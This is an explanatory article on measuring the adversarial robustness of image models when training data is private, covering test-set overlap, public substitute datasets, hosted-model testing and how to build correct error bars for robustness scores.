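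More recent experiments confirm that data can affect adversarial robustness but suggest that the training method matters more. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated a well-known experiment that trains ordinary networks on a version of CIFAR-10 altered to keep mainly the features an adversarially trained network relies on. The altered data alone gave the networks some robustness, but at a perturbation budget of 8/255 their accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

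*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimates that models trained on web-crawled data would need about 29 times as many examples as models trained on other data to reach the same robustness. The exact ratio means little, because the estimate for the web-crawled group is 7.65 quadrillion examples, about 25 million times the size of JFT-300M. It is more believable that this group would need more examples, which suggests that the source of the images matters as well as their number.

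### Test images in the training data

A dataset with hundreds of millions of web images will probably contain some of the images in public test sets. Sun and colleagues found that 5,536 of the 50,000 images (11%) in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, had near-duplicates in JFT-300M. Under 2% had near-duplicates in ImageNet's own training set. When they removed the images duplicated in JFT-300M from the test, the accuracy of their JFT-trained network went from 79.2% to 79.3%.

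Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP without the images that most resembled the test set. They started with about 200 million images from LAION-400M and added the ImageNet training set. For each test image, they found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set, then removed every LAION image that was more similar than that. The remaining LAION images were no more similar to the test set than ImageNet's training images are.

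Removing the training images that overlapped with ImageNet-Sketch took out 8.3 million images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test set from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, it took out 5.7 million and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. Doing the same for four other test sets changed accuracy by less than 1% in relative terms. An ImageNet-trained model with similar ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so overlap explains roughly 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead.

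Retraining was essential to this result. Before retraining, the team had found that CLIP correctly classified 69% of sketches with a duplicate in the training data, but only 35% of those with nothing similar in it. That comparison makes overlap look much more important than it is, perhaps because sketches that are common on the web are also easier to recognise.

Both studies suggest that overlap has little effect on most ordinary accuracy scores, but neither measured accuracy under attack. Overlap could matter more there, because training tends to make a model very confident about images in its training data, and an attacker may need to alter an image more to overturn a confident answer. In the mixture-of-experts comparison, both models trained on the same images, so overlap would favour V-MoE only if its extra parameters helped it memorise more of them. If 11% of the test images had near-duplicates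 in JFT and V-MoE gained ten points more than ViT on those images, its overall lead would grow by 1.1 points.

Google researchers can filter test images out of the pre-training data. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), for example, removed ImageNet validation images from JFT before training. Outsiders can't check how many duplicates such a filter missed.

### Training on part of the data

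The holder of a dataset can train on selected parts of it to find out which properties matter. Sun and colleagues pre-trained networks on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million JFT images and found that object detection performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images. They also compared two sets of 30 million images, one labelled with about 1,000 categories and the other with all 18,291. The detection scores were 31.2 and 31.9 out of 100, so the extra categories made little difference.

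The same experiment, training V-MoE on JFT with 1,000 categories, could help explain why adding experts improved robustness more clearly on JFT than after fine-tuning on ImageNet. It would test whether a large number of experts is useful only when there are many categories to divide among them. Only Google can run it, because JFT has not been released.

With public data, anyone can try such experiments. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP performed about as well when trained on a selection of 100 million images, a quarter of LAION-400M, as when trained on their full training set, and they released the selection.

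### Reasons for withholding the data

The mixture-of-experts paper says only that JFT is proprietary. Copyright, privacy and commercial value can be good reasons for a company not to release such a dataset, but none of them justifies withholding every kind of description of it.

**Copyright.** The images come from all over the web, and a company that republished them could face claims from their owners. This risk is a strong reason not to distribute copies, but a weaker reason not to distribute links, which is how LAION shares its datasets. It does not apply to statistics about the images.

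Releasing the pre-training data could violate people's privacy, because web images show identifiable people and some of JFT's labels depend on user feedback. Even a list of links could expose someone who later deletes a photograph. But publishing the number of images in each category, or the share that contain faces, would not identify anyone.

One reason to withhold the data is its **commercial value**. Competitors could use a dataset closely related to Google's image search, and a detailed account of the labelling algorithm would help them build their own. Of the three reasons, only this one applies to some descriptions of the data as well as the images. It is hard to apply to basic statistics, since Google published many of them in 2017.

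Some useful disclosures would do the data's holder almost no harm. Google could publish the file names of the 5,536 ImageNet images that have near-duplicates in JFT. Those images are already public, so the list would reveal little about the rest of JFT. Anyone with a JFT-trained model could then compare its accuracy under attack on those images and on the other ImageNet images.

### Public datasets can disappear too

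80 Million Tiny Images was a public collection of 32-by-32-pixel web images and the source of CIFAR-10. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 more of its images as extra data for adversarial training, and many of the most robust CIFAR-10 models of the time used them. In 2020, after other researchers found racist and misogynistic labels in the collection, its creators at MIT withdrew it and asked people to delete their copies.

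The published scores remained testable because CIFAR-10 and the trained models were still available, but repeating the training meant using images that the creators had asked everyone to delete. Later researchers replaced these with computer-generated images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack for a CIFAR-10 model trained entirely on synthetic images, which beat the previous record. Its best model, trained on one real image for every seven synthetic ones, reached 73.71%.

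In December 2023, LAION took down LAION-5B, a set of more than five billion links to captioned images, after Stanford researchers reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. It took down LAION-400M at the same time. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version of LAION-5B with about 2,200 links removed. Models trained on the original stayed available, so outsiders could still attack them. But for eight months, researchers who had not already downloaded the training data had no official source for it, and since then they have had only the cleaned version.

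The takedown removed too small a share of the links to change a robustness score noticeably. Dead links are a bigger problem for anyone repeating the training. Even before the takedown, Mayilvahanan and colleagues could download only 377 million of the 400 million images in LAION-400M.

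## Can released weights, substitute datasets or hosted models make up for missing data?

Released weights, substitute datasets and hosted models can only partly make up for missing data. Released weights let outsiders measure how robust a particular model is, but not find out why. A substitute dataset lets them test whether a training method works on other data. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers and answers requests over the internet, so a test of it measures how the provider's whole system behaved that day. None of these can show whether the original pre-training run turned out unusually well by chance.

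### Testing released models

A company can release a model without releasing its training data. Google has published the weights of SigLIP, a family of models that match images with text, although it pre-trained them on its private WebLI collection. Yet Google gave private data as its reason for withholding the models in its mixture-of-experts paper.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 released vision models, pre-trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The experiments took 322.5 GPU hours, about as many as training ten of the small CIFAR-10 models that Debenedetti and colleagues studied.

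The study altered ImageNet images in five ways: random colour and brightness changes, overlaid circles, overlaid polygons, objects pasted onto new backgrounds, and ordinary corruption such as noise, blur and fog. It counted the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R as a sixth attack. It reported the attack success rate among images that the model first classified correctly, averaged over the six categories.

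Unlike PGD, these attacks have no perturbation budget, don't use gradients, and don't search for the change that hurts a given model most. A model can do fairly well against them and still have no robustness to an attack that does search. The study's scores for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 average to a success rate of about 26%, but *Double Visual Defense* reports that a higher-resolution version of the same model had 0% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at a budget of 4/255.

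The study first related the attack success rate (ASR, in percent) to the number of training images alone:

ASR = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(images)

Each tenfold increase in data goes with a success rate 3.16 points lower. But larger datasets usually go with larger models, and the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59. When the study put both into the formula, most of the apparent benefit of data disappeared:

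ASR = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

The first formula's estimate of the effect of data is confounded, because part of that effect comes from model size. The two formulas agree exactly if models with ten times the data have, on average, about 1.6 times the parameters. The second formula predicts a gain of 2.70 points from that difference in size and 0.46 from the extra data, which add up to the first formula's 3.16. Between the smallest and largest datasets in the study, the first formula predicts a gain of about 13 points from data and the second only 2.

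The study gives no error bars for either formula, and the answer to the question about them in its NeurIPS checklist is "No". But it reports every model's scores, so anyone can estimate the uncertainty. An ordinary least-squares fit to those scores gives almost the same coefficients, with a standard error of about 1.6 points for the 0.46 coefficient. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 3.7 points per tenfold increase in data, a range that includes both zero and the original 3.16. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation treats the models as independent, although many share a dataset or design.

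The result depends heavily on one model, ViT-MAE, which had by far the highest success rate. ViT-MAE was not designed to classify images directly, and the study froze the network and trained a single classification layer on top of it. The resulting classifier reached only 52.3% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images. Without ViT-MAE, the trend in the second formula reverses, and ten times the data goes with a success rate about 0.9 points higher.

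Comparisons within one family of models are more informative because fewer other things differ between the models. Meta trained four DINOv2 models of different sizes on the same 142 million images. From the smallest to the largest, the average success rate falls from 32.6% to 10.3%, or about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This agrees well with the second formula. For data, the closest comparison is between two ViT-L/14 models from Meta's MetaCLIP project, one trained on 400 million image-text pairs and the other on 2.5 billion. The success rate falls from 27.1% to 24.3%, or about 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in data. Each of these models comes from a single training run, but the pair suggests data matters more than 0.46 points would imply.

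The study also names poor dataset documentation as a limitation. For example, it lists WebLI at 22 billion images, while Google has described it as having about 10 billion. The difference is small on a logarithmic scale, but it shows that outsiders can be unsure even of a private dataset's size.

Outside researchers know still less about the quality of the pre-training data. In one study of 36 models, the largest DINOv2 model was the most robust, ahead of SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images. The study attributes this to Meta's careful selection of images. That may be right, but DINOv2 also differs from SigLIP in its training method, and Meta has not released the 142 million images it used. Testing the explanation would require retraining DINOv2 on less carefully chosen images.

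### Public stand-ins for OpenAI's dataset

CLIP's private training set has several public substitutes, all made from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

A German non-profit built LAION-400M by collecting images with their captions and keeping the pairs that OpenAI's released CLIP model scored as matching. The dataset therefore reflects CLIP's scoring, including its mistakes.

DataComp-1B came from a competition to find the best way to filter a fixed pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. The filter that produced it kept about 1.3 billion pairs, using CLIP scores and favouring images similar to those in ImageNet. The high ImageNet accuracy of models trained on it is therefore partly a result of how the data was selected, which matters because most robustness tests of these models use ImageNet.

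MetaCLIP follows OpenAI's method most closely. Meta's researchers used OpenAI's short description to rebuild the list of 500,000 search terms, kept image-caption pairs whose captions contained one of them, and limited the number of pairs for each term so that common subjects would not dominate. They did not use a CLIP model to choose the pairs.

The 36-model study includes two CLIP models with the same ViT-B/32 architecture, one trained on OpenAI's data and one on LAION-400M. Their attack success rates, where lower is better, were:

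| Attack | OpenAI's data | LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and brightness changes | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| Overlaid circles | 69.2% | 63.5% |
| Overlaid polygons | 73.2% | 76.7% |
| Objects on new backgrounds | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| Noise, blur and other corruption | 35.6% | 38.4% |
| Artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Average of the six | 42.8% | 41.9% |

Each model does better on three of the six attacks. The averages are so close that the choice of attacks decides which model has the better average. For example, a summary table in the study's appendix seems to leave out ImageNet-R, and in that table OpenAI's model leads, 46.0% to 46.2%.

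The largest gap, 6.3 points on ImageNet-R, is about ten times the sampling error because the dataset has 30,000 images. But the success rates also contain estimation error. Artistic renditions have no unaltered originals, so the study estimated each model's success rate from its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. On attacks for which the originals were available, this method gave estimates that were too low by 3.09 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93. If the errors for the two models were independent, they could shift the gap by two or three points.

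Random variation between training runs could also contribute to the gap. If the standard deviation between runs were 2.2 points, a gap of 6.3 points would be only about two standard deviations of the difference between two runs. OpenAI and the group that trained the LAION model may also have used different training settings. The result does not hold for a larger architecture. In *Double Visual Defense*, the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M is less accurate on ImageNet-R than OpenAI's, at 84.9% against 87.8%.

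One pair of runs is good evidence that public data can produce a model about as robust as OpenAI's against these attacks, since a single example is enough to show that something is possible. It is not enough to establish that LAION's data is better for artistic renditions, or that OpenAI's is better for noise and blur.

Outsiders could improve the comparison by training the LAION model several more times. If five runs all had success rates between 19% and 22% on ImageNet-R, OpenAI's 26.7% would be hard to explain as luck. But outsiders can't repeat the training on OpenAI's data, so they would have to assume that those runs vary about as much as the LAION runs.

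### Adversarial training on a billion public images

Substitute datasets are most useful for testing a method from start to finish. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) used their AdvXL method for adversarial training on DataComp-1B. Earlier large-scale work on robustness had mostly used ImageNet, which is about a thousand times smaller.

The main obstacle was the compute required, which AdvXL reduces by splitting training into two stages. A long first stage uses shrunken images and only one or two PGD steps per image, followed by a short second stage with full-size images and three steps. Since web images have captions instead of class labels, the attack alters each image to weaken its match with its caption, and the network learns to restore that match. The team estimates that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken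 about 20 times as much compute.

AdvXL's largest model, with about a billion parameters, had 71.0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, up from the previous best of 59.6%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 78.9% to 83.9%. AdvXL trains only against changes that limit each pixel separately, but the model also beat earlier ones by 13 to 14 points against attacks that limit the total change to the image. The AutoAttack score comes from 5,000 images, so its standard error is about 0.6 points, far too small to explain the 11.4-point gain.

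How much of that gain comes from the data is less clear, because the team usually changed several things together. These are some of the steps along the way, scored with twenty-step PGD:

| Model | Training data | Images processed, counting repeats | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 0.29 billion | 55.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet and ImageNet-21k | 0.29 billion | 56.1% |
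| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet and ImageNet-21k | 0.83 billion | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet and LAION-400M | 2.6 billion | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet and DataComp-1B | 5.2 billion | 68.2% |

Only the step from the first row to the second changes the data alone. Using roughly ten times as many distinct images raised accuracy under attack by 1.1 points. Longer training on the same data then added 2.2 points.

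The effect of more data also seems to depend on model size, and may be much greater for large models than for small ones. With ImageNet alone, the larger ViT-H/14 was slightly less robust than ViT-L/16 (54.8% against 55.0%). With ImageNet-21k and longer training, it was 2.2 points more robust. The second formula in the 36-model study can't account for this, because it adds a fixed amount for data regardless of model size.

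Wang and colleagues report one score per model, as the mixture-of-experts paper did. But they released their code and used public data, so another laboratory could repeat the training with a new seed and measure how much the scores vary. It would need a large budget, since the team describes training at this scale as taking thousands of GPU-days or TPU-days, and had help from Google's programmes for donating computing time. The laboratory might also be unable to download all the data, because DataComp-1B is a list of links, some of which will have stopped working.

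*Double Visual Defense*, a later project that shares two researchers with AdvXL, adversarially trained a CLIP model from scratch on DataComp-1B, a public web dataset. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, the model's ImageNet accuracy was 60.0%. The best earlier model in the comparison, a version of OpenAI's CLIP adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet, reached 42.5%. The new model is also larger and uses bigger images, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of adversarial pre-training. The team promised to release its code and weights, which would let outsiders attack the finished model and repeat the method.

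Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined released weights with substitute data in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. They argue that adversarial fine-tuning damages CLIP's general abilities when it uses data unlike CLIP's original training data. They would have liked to use that original data, but it is private, so they drew a million pairs at random from the LAION-400M links that still worked. They report better results than earlier methods on 14 datasets, and further improvement with more web data.

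This is useful evidence that captioned web images suit CLIP better than labelled ImageNet images, but it can't show how close LAION comes to OpenAI's original data. Only OpenAI could find out whether fine-tuning on that data would have preserved much more of CLIP's ability.

### Models that stay on the provider's computers

Everyone tests the same model when a company releases its weights, but outsiders can't be sure what they are testing when the model is hosted. Two position papers on language models describe this problem: *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025).

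Providers often put filters around a model to block suspicious requests or answers. Suppose a filter stops a share q of attacks, and the model fails on a share m of those that get through. An outsider then measures

attack success rate = (1 − q) · m

An attack success rate of 10% could come from a model that fails 10% of the time with no filter, or from a much weaker model that fails 50% of the time behind a filter that stops 80% of attacks. If the provider later loosens that filter to stop only 60%, the success rate doubles to 20% although the model has not changed. An outsider who sees only the success rates cannot tell whether the model or the filter changed.

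Schwinn and colleagues give the example of a 2023 study in which Zou and colleagues found that attacks developed on open models also worked on the largest proprietary ones. Providers soon updated some of those models, and the attacks stopped working. Outsiders still can't tell whether the models became more robust or the providers blocked those particular attacks. Someone who repeats the experiment and gets a much lower success rate therefore learns little about whether the original figure was correct.

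Providers also change their systems without announcing it, so two teams may test different versions under the same name. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers then can't confirm whether a behaviour persists from one version to the next. Recording the version number helps only while the provider keeps that version available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so outsiders can no longer repeat tests of the model there.

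Hosted models can affect the scores of models with released weights, because many studies use a hosted language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. If the provider updates the judge, the same answers can get a different score.

Testing hosted systems is still useful because, as Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, real attackers have to get past the whole system, including its filters. A company or regulator may therefore care most about the system's score, but that score is poor evidence about the model or how its developers trained it. For research on hosted models, Schwinn and colleagues propose that providers offer access to fixed versions and guarantee to keep them running for a stated period. They also recommend doing more of the research on open models, which now have many of the same abilities.

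A fixed hosted version of the V-MoE that Google pre-trained on JFT would let outsiders upload ImageNet images altered by Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that needs no gradients, and check whether V-MoE keeps its lead over ViT-B/32. They could not run PGD directly, follow how an attack changes the routing, or force a token through a different expert. Their attacks would therefore be weaker, and their scores would be looser upper bounds on robust accuracy than scores from released weights.

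### Disclosure without release

Companies can also describe their data without letting anyone use it, but on the whole they have been doing this less. For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score major AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the 2025 edition, and training data was among the least disclosed subjects. The fall may partly reflect changes in the questions and in the companies covered. Because the index measures whether a company has published information, an outsider could not use a high score to judge whether the data made a model robust.

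Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Under the European Commission's template, companies name large public datasets, describe private ones in general terms, and list the web domains that supplied the most scraped material. They give the amount of data only in broad ranges.

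Such a summary could suggest explanations for a difference in robustness. If OpenAI's summary for a CLIP model listed few art websites, that might help explain why its ViT-B/32 does worse than LAION's on artistic renditions. But the summary would not give the number of drawings in the dataset, and nobody could use it to check for copies of test images or to train a second model. Its size ranges would also be too broad to use in a formula like the one in the 36-model study.

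The rule would probably not cover the models in the mixture-of-experts paper. It applies to general-purpose models on the market, and these are image classifiers that Google has not released.

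## What should an error bar on a robustness score contain?

An error bar on a robustness score should cover every source of random variation in the score, or the paper should state which sources the bar leaves out. The score can change with the choice of test images, the run of the attack and the training seed. For a language model, it can also change with the sampled outputs and the choice of grader. Each source needs its own calculation, and an error bar that covers only one can be far too short.

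### The finite test set

A classifier with 60% robust accuracy on 10,000 test images would get a slightly different score on another 10,000, because the test images are a sample of all the images someone might have used.

The standard deviation is the typical distance of individual values from their mean. Here each image counts as 1 if the classifier withstands the attack and 0 if it doesn't, so the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49. The standard error is the standard deviation of the score itself: how much it would vary from one test set to the next. For a share p of n independent inputs, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

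SE = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above. If many researchers each drew their own test set and calculated an interval, about 95% of those intervals would contain the accuracy on the whole population of images.

| Test inputs | Standard error | 95% interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images | 0.49 points | 59.0% to 61.0% |
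| 5,000 images | 0.69 points | 58.6% to 61.4% |
| 100 prompts | 4.9 points | 50.4% to 69.6% |

Readers can compute the sampling part of the error bar from the original team's score and the number of inputs, n. Without the score, they can still bound it, because the standard error can't exceed 0.5/√n. If Google's mixture-of-experts team scored all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the standard error from sampling is at most 0.22 percentage points for every point on its ImageNet curves.

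Whether an error bar should include sampling error depends on the claim. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues separate accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions (*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, 2026, from the US standards agency NIST). Someone who cares only about these 10,000 images can leave sampling error out. Two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*. Most robustness claims are about images in general, so they need the wider interval that includes sampling error.

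### Randomness in the attack

PGD usually starts from a random point, so an image may survive one run of the attack and fall in the next. Suppose 58% of the 10,000 images always survive, 38% always fall, and 4% survive half the time. The average score is still 60%. Miller splits the variance (the square of the standard error) into two parts:

SE² = ( V_between + V_within / K ) / n

V_between measures how much the images differ in their chance of survival. V_within is the average variance from repeating the attack on the same image, and K is the number of attack runs averaged. In the example, V_between is 0.23 and V_within is 0.01, which add up to p(1 − p) = 0.24.

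The standard error of 0.49 points from a single attack run therefore already includes the attack's randomness, as long as each image gets its own random start. Adding evaluation variance to it would count that randomness twice.

The opposite mistake, repeating the attack on the same images and reporting the spread of the scores, is more serious. It would give a standard deviation of √(0.01 / 10,000), or 0.10 points, which is about a fifth of the true standard error because the images never change. For this reason, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) criticises language-model benchmarks that use run-to-run spread as their only measure of noise.

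Repeated attacks still help estimate V_within, and image-by-image results estimate it much more precisely than total scores do. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions answered five times each, the estimate of this noise from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

### Sampled outputs and related prompts

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. The formula above still works, with prompts in place of images and sampled outputs in place of attack runs, but V_within is often much larger.

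Suppose a model resists 60% of attacks on 100 prompts, and two thirds of the variance comes from sampling outputs, as in one of Miller's worked examples. With one output per prompt, the standard error is 4.9 points. With ten, it falls to 3.1, but it can't fall below 2.8 however many outputs are sampled, because there are still only 100 prompts. Treating the 1,000 outputs as independent tests would give 1.5 points, half the correct figure of 3.1.

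Setting the model's temperature (the randomness in its word choice) to zero removes the sampling noise, but Miller advises against doing this just to shrink the error bar. In his example with true-or-false questions, it triples V_between, because a question the model got right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right. It can also shift the average score, so the test no longer measures the model as people use it.

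Prompts also come in related groups, such as one request worded five ways. If a model resists one wording it will probably resist the others, and the 100 prompts then carry less information than 100 unrelated ones. Miller's correction adds the products of deviations within each group:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄), summed over all ordered pairs of different prompts i and j in the same group

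where sᵢ is the score on prompt i and s̄ is the average. For equal groups of m prompts with a correlation of r between scores in a group, this multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1) · r). With 20 requests in five wordings each and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error rises from 4.9 to 8.5 points. The effect can be large in practice too. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller's clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

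### The grader

A person or program has to decide whether each answer counts as a successful attack. If a language model grades the same answer inconsistently, that randomness is part of V_within, and regrading averages it out. Consistent mistakes are worse because they move the score in one direction and regrading doesn't reveal them.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that high agreement between a language-model grader and human graders isn't enough to protect against false findings. On five-point ratings, the risk was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90 by several common measures, a level researchers often call "almost perfect". With pass-or-fail grades, closer agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

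Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference. People grade a random sample of the answers, and the average difference between their grades and the grader's is added to the score. In its simplest form,

corrected score = average grader score + average of (human − grader) on the checked answers

SE² ≈ V_grader / n + V_difference / m

where V_grader and V_difference are the variances of the grader's scores and of those differences, and m is the number of answers that people checked.

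Suppose the grader reports that the model resisted attacks on 60 of 100 prompts. People check 25 answers and find three where the grader missed a successful attack, with no mistakes the other way. The corrected score is 48%, with a standard error of about 8 points. The error bar should be longer after the correction, because 25 checks show that 60% is probably too high but don't determine the right figure closely. Arawjo's software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human grades.

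### Small tests and scores near 100%

The 1.96 rule relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values are approximately normal. The rule works well on 10,000 images. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated data with true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

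The rule fails completely for a model that resists all 100 attacks. Its standard error is √(1 × 0 / 100), which is zero, as if 100 prompts had proved the model perfectly robust. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among other methods:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For 100 successes out of 100, this gives 96.3% to 100%. For 60 out of 100, it gives 50.2% to 69.1%, almost the same as the simple rule. The choice of formula therefore matters most for very robust or very weak models.

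Arawjo also recommends Wilson intervals for tests with fewer than 100 items. Both papers warn against bootstrap intervals (which resample the existing data many times) at that size because they tend to be too narrow. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, so the three largely agree once you account for test size.

### Comparing two models on the same inputs

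Robustness papers usually claim that one model is more robust than another. Suppose a second classifier scores 61% on the same 10,000 images. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is

√( SE_A² + SE_B² ) = 0.69 points

and the 95% interval for the one-point lead runs from −0.4 to +2.4. That looks inconclusive.

But the models faced the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The luck of the test set therefore affects both scores in much the same way. What matters is how often the models disagree:

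| | B correct under attack | B wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A correct under attack | 5,700 | 300 |
| A wrong under attack | 400 | 3,600 |

The 9,300 images on which the models agree say nothing about which is better. On the other 700, two equally robust models would each win about half the time, but B won 400 and A won 300. McNemar's test measures how surprising that is. With b images that only A gets right and c that only B gets right,

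z = (c − b) / √(b + c) = 100 / √700 = 3.8

A gap that large would arise by chance about twice in 10,000 tests if the models were equally robust. The paired standard error of the difference is

√( b + c − (c − b)²/n ) / n = 0.26 points

so the 95% interval for B's lead is 0.5 to 1.5 points. The same scores that looked inconclusive now show a clear difference.

Pairing also reduces the number of images a test needs. Miller's sample-size formula for detecting a true difference δ with 80% probability is

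n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V_diff / δ²

where V_diff is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on one image. Detecting a one-point lead takes about 5,500 images if the models disagree as often as in the table, and about 37,500 if the analyst ignores the pairing. With only 100 prompts and the same rate of disagreement, the smallest detectable difference is about 7 points. For tests that small, Arawjo recommends a version of McNemar's test called mid-p, and the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one to both b and c before calculating the difference.

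An outsider can't do any of this from two published accuracies, because they don't show how often the models disagree. The original team would need to publish each model's result on each image. For Google's V-MoE and ViT, that would be a file of zeros and ones for each model and attack budget, which would reveal almost nothing about the private training images.

Papers that compare many models also need to correct for the number of comparisons. The mixture-of-experts paper tested five different numbers of experts, which makes ten pairs. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software package for this kind of analysis, reports that a third of the gaps between neighbours in a public ranking of language models were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

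### Training seeds

McNemar's test can show that one trained model is more robust than another, but not that its training method is better, because another seed might have reversed the result. Comparing the methods requires training several models with each.

Suppose a team trains the 60% classifier with three seeds and gets 59.8%, 60.0% and 60.2% on the same images. With R runs, scores aᵣ and average ā, the standard deviation is

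s = √( Σ (aᵣ − ā)² / (R − 1) ) = 0.2 points

and the standard error of the average is s/√R, or 0.12 points. Multiplying by 1.96 would give an interval of ±0.23, which is too narrow because three runs give only a rough idea of the standard deviation. Student's t distribution allows for this by using a larger multiplier, t. For three runs it is 4.30, and the interval becomes ±0.50.

The standard deviation has a confidence interval of its own, which comes from the chi-squared distribution:

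s · √( (R − 1) / χ²_upper ) to s · √( (R − 1) / χ²_lower )

where χ²_upper and χ²_lower cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. For an observed standard deviation of 0.2 points, the results are:

| Training runs | Multiplier t | 95% interval of the average | 95% interval of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±0.50 | 0.10 to 1.26 |
| 5 | 2.78 | ±0.25 | 0.12 to 0.57 |
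| 10 | 2.26 | ±0.14 | 0.14 to 0.37 |

With three runs, the true standard deviation could be from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate, and with five runs, from about 0.6 to 2.9 times. Three closely matching scores are therefore weak evidence that a method gives consistent results.

These intervals assume that the runs are independent and that scores from different seeds follow a normal distribution. Three runs are too few to test for normality. If one seed in twenty produced a badly trained model, a team with three seeds would have an 86% chance of seeing none.

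Image-by-image results can't replace the extra training runs. An attack's random starts affect each image separately, but a training seed changes the whole model, so many images can flip together. Wang points out that this is why the formula for V_within fails for training seeds. If the 4% of images that survive half the time flip independently, the score has a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If a seed makes them all survive or all fall, the score is either 62% or 58%, and the standard deviation is 2 points.

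A paper also has to say what its error bar shows. If it reports "60.0 ± 0.2" from three runs, the 0.2 could be a standard deviation, a standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval. The standard deviation would then be 0.2, 0.35 or 0.08 points, respectively. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't study adversarial attacks, states that its error bars are standard deviations over three seeds, so a reader can calculate the standard error and the 95% interval.

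### Best seeds and partial repeats

Some teams train several models and report the best. For normally distributed scores, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the method's mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above. If the standard deviation is 0.8 points, a team that reports its best of five runs gains an average of about 0.9 points over a rival that trained once, even when the two methods are identical. Reporting the best of five for both methods removes that advantage only if their scores vary equally, because the method with more variable scores gains more.

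It is reasonable for a company that wants to release a model to choose the best one. If it chooses using separate validation images, the test score is a fair estimate of that model's accuracy under the attack, but it overestimates the accuracy that the method will usually produce.

An error bar based only on repeated fine-tuning leaves out the variation between pre-training runs. In the earlier illustration, the standard deviation was 0.8 points between pre-training runs (σ_pre) and 0.3 points between fine-tuning runs (σ_fine). A team that fine-tunes one pre-trained model five times would calculate a standard error of 0.3/√5, or 0.13 points, when the correct figure is √(0.8² + 0.3²/5), or 0.81 points. Fine-tuning a hundred times would reduce the correct figure only to 0.80 points.

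### Adding the parts together

Independent sources of error add as variances, so the standard errors have to be squared before adding. For P pre-training runs, with F fine-tuning runs from each, the total is approximately

SE² ≈ ( V_between + V_within / K ) / n + σ_pre² / P + σ_fine² / (P · F)

For a language model with a corrected grader, the sum also includes V_difference / m. The formula slightly overstates the total because it counts images that flip independently between seeds in both the test-set and training parts.

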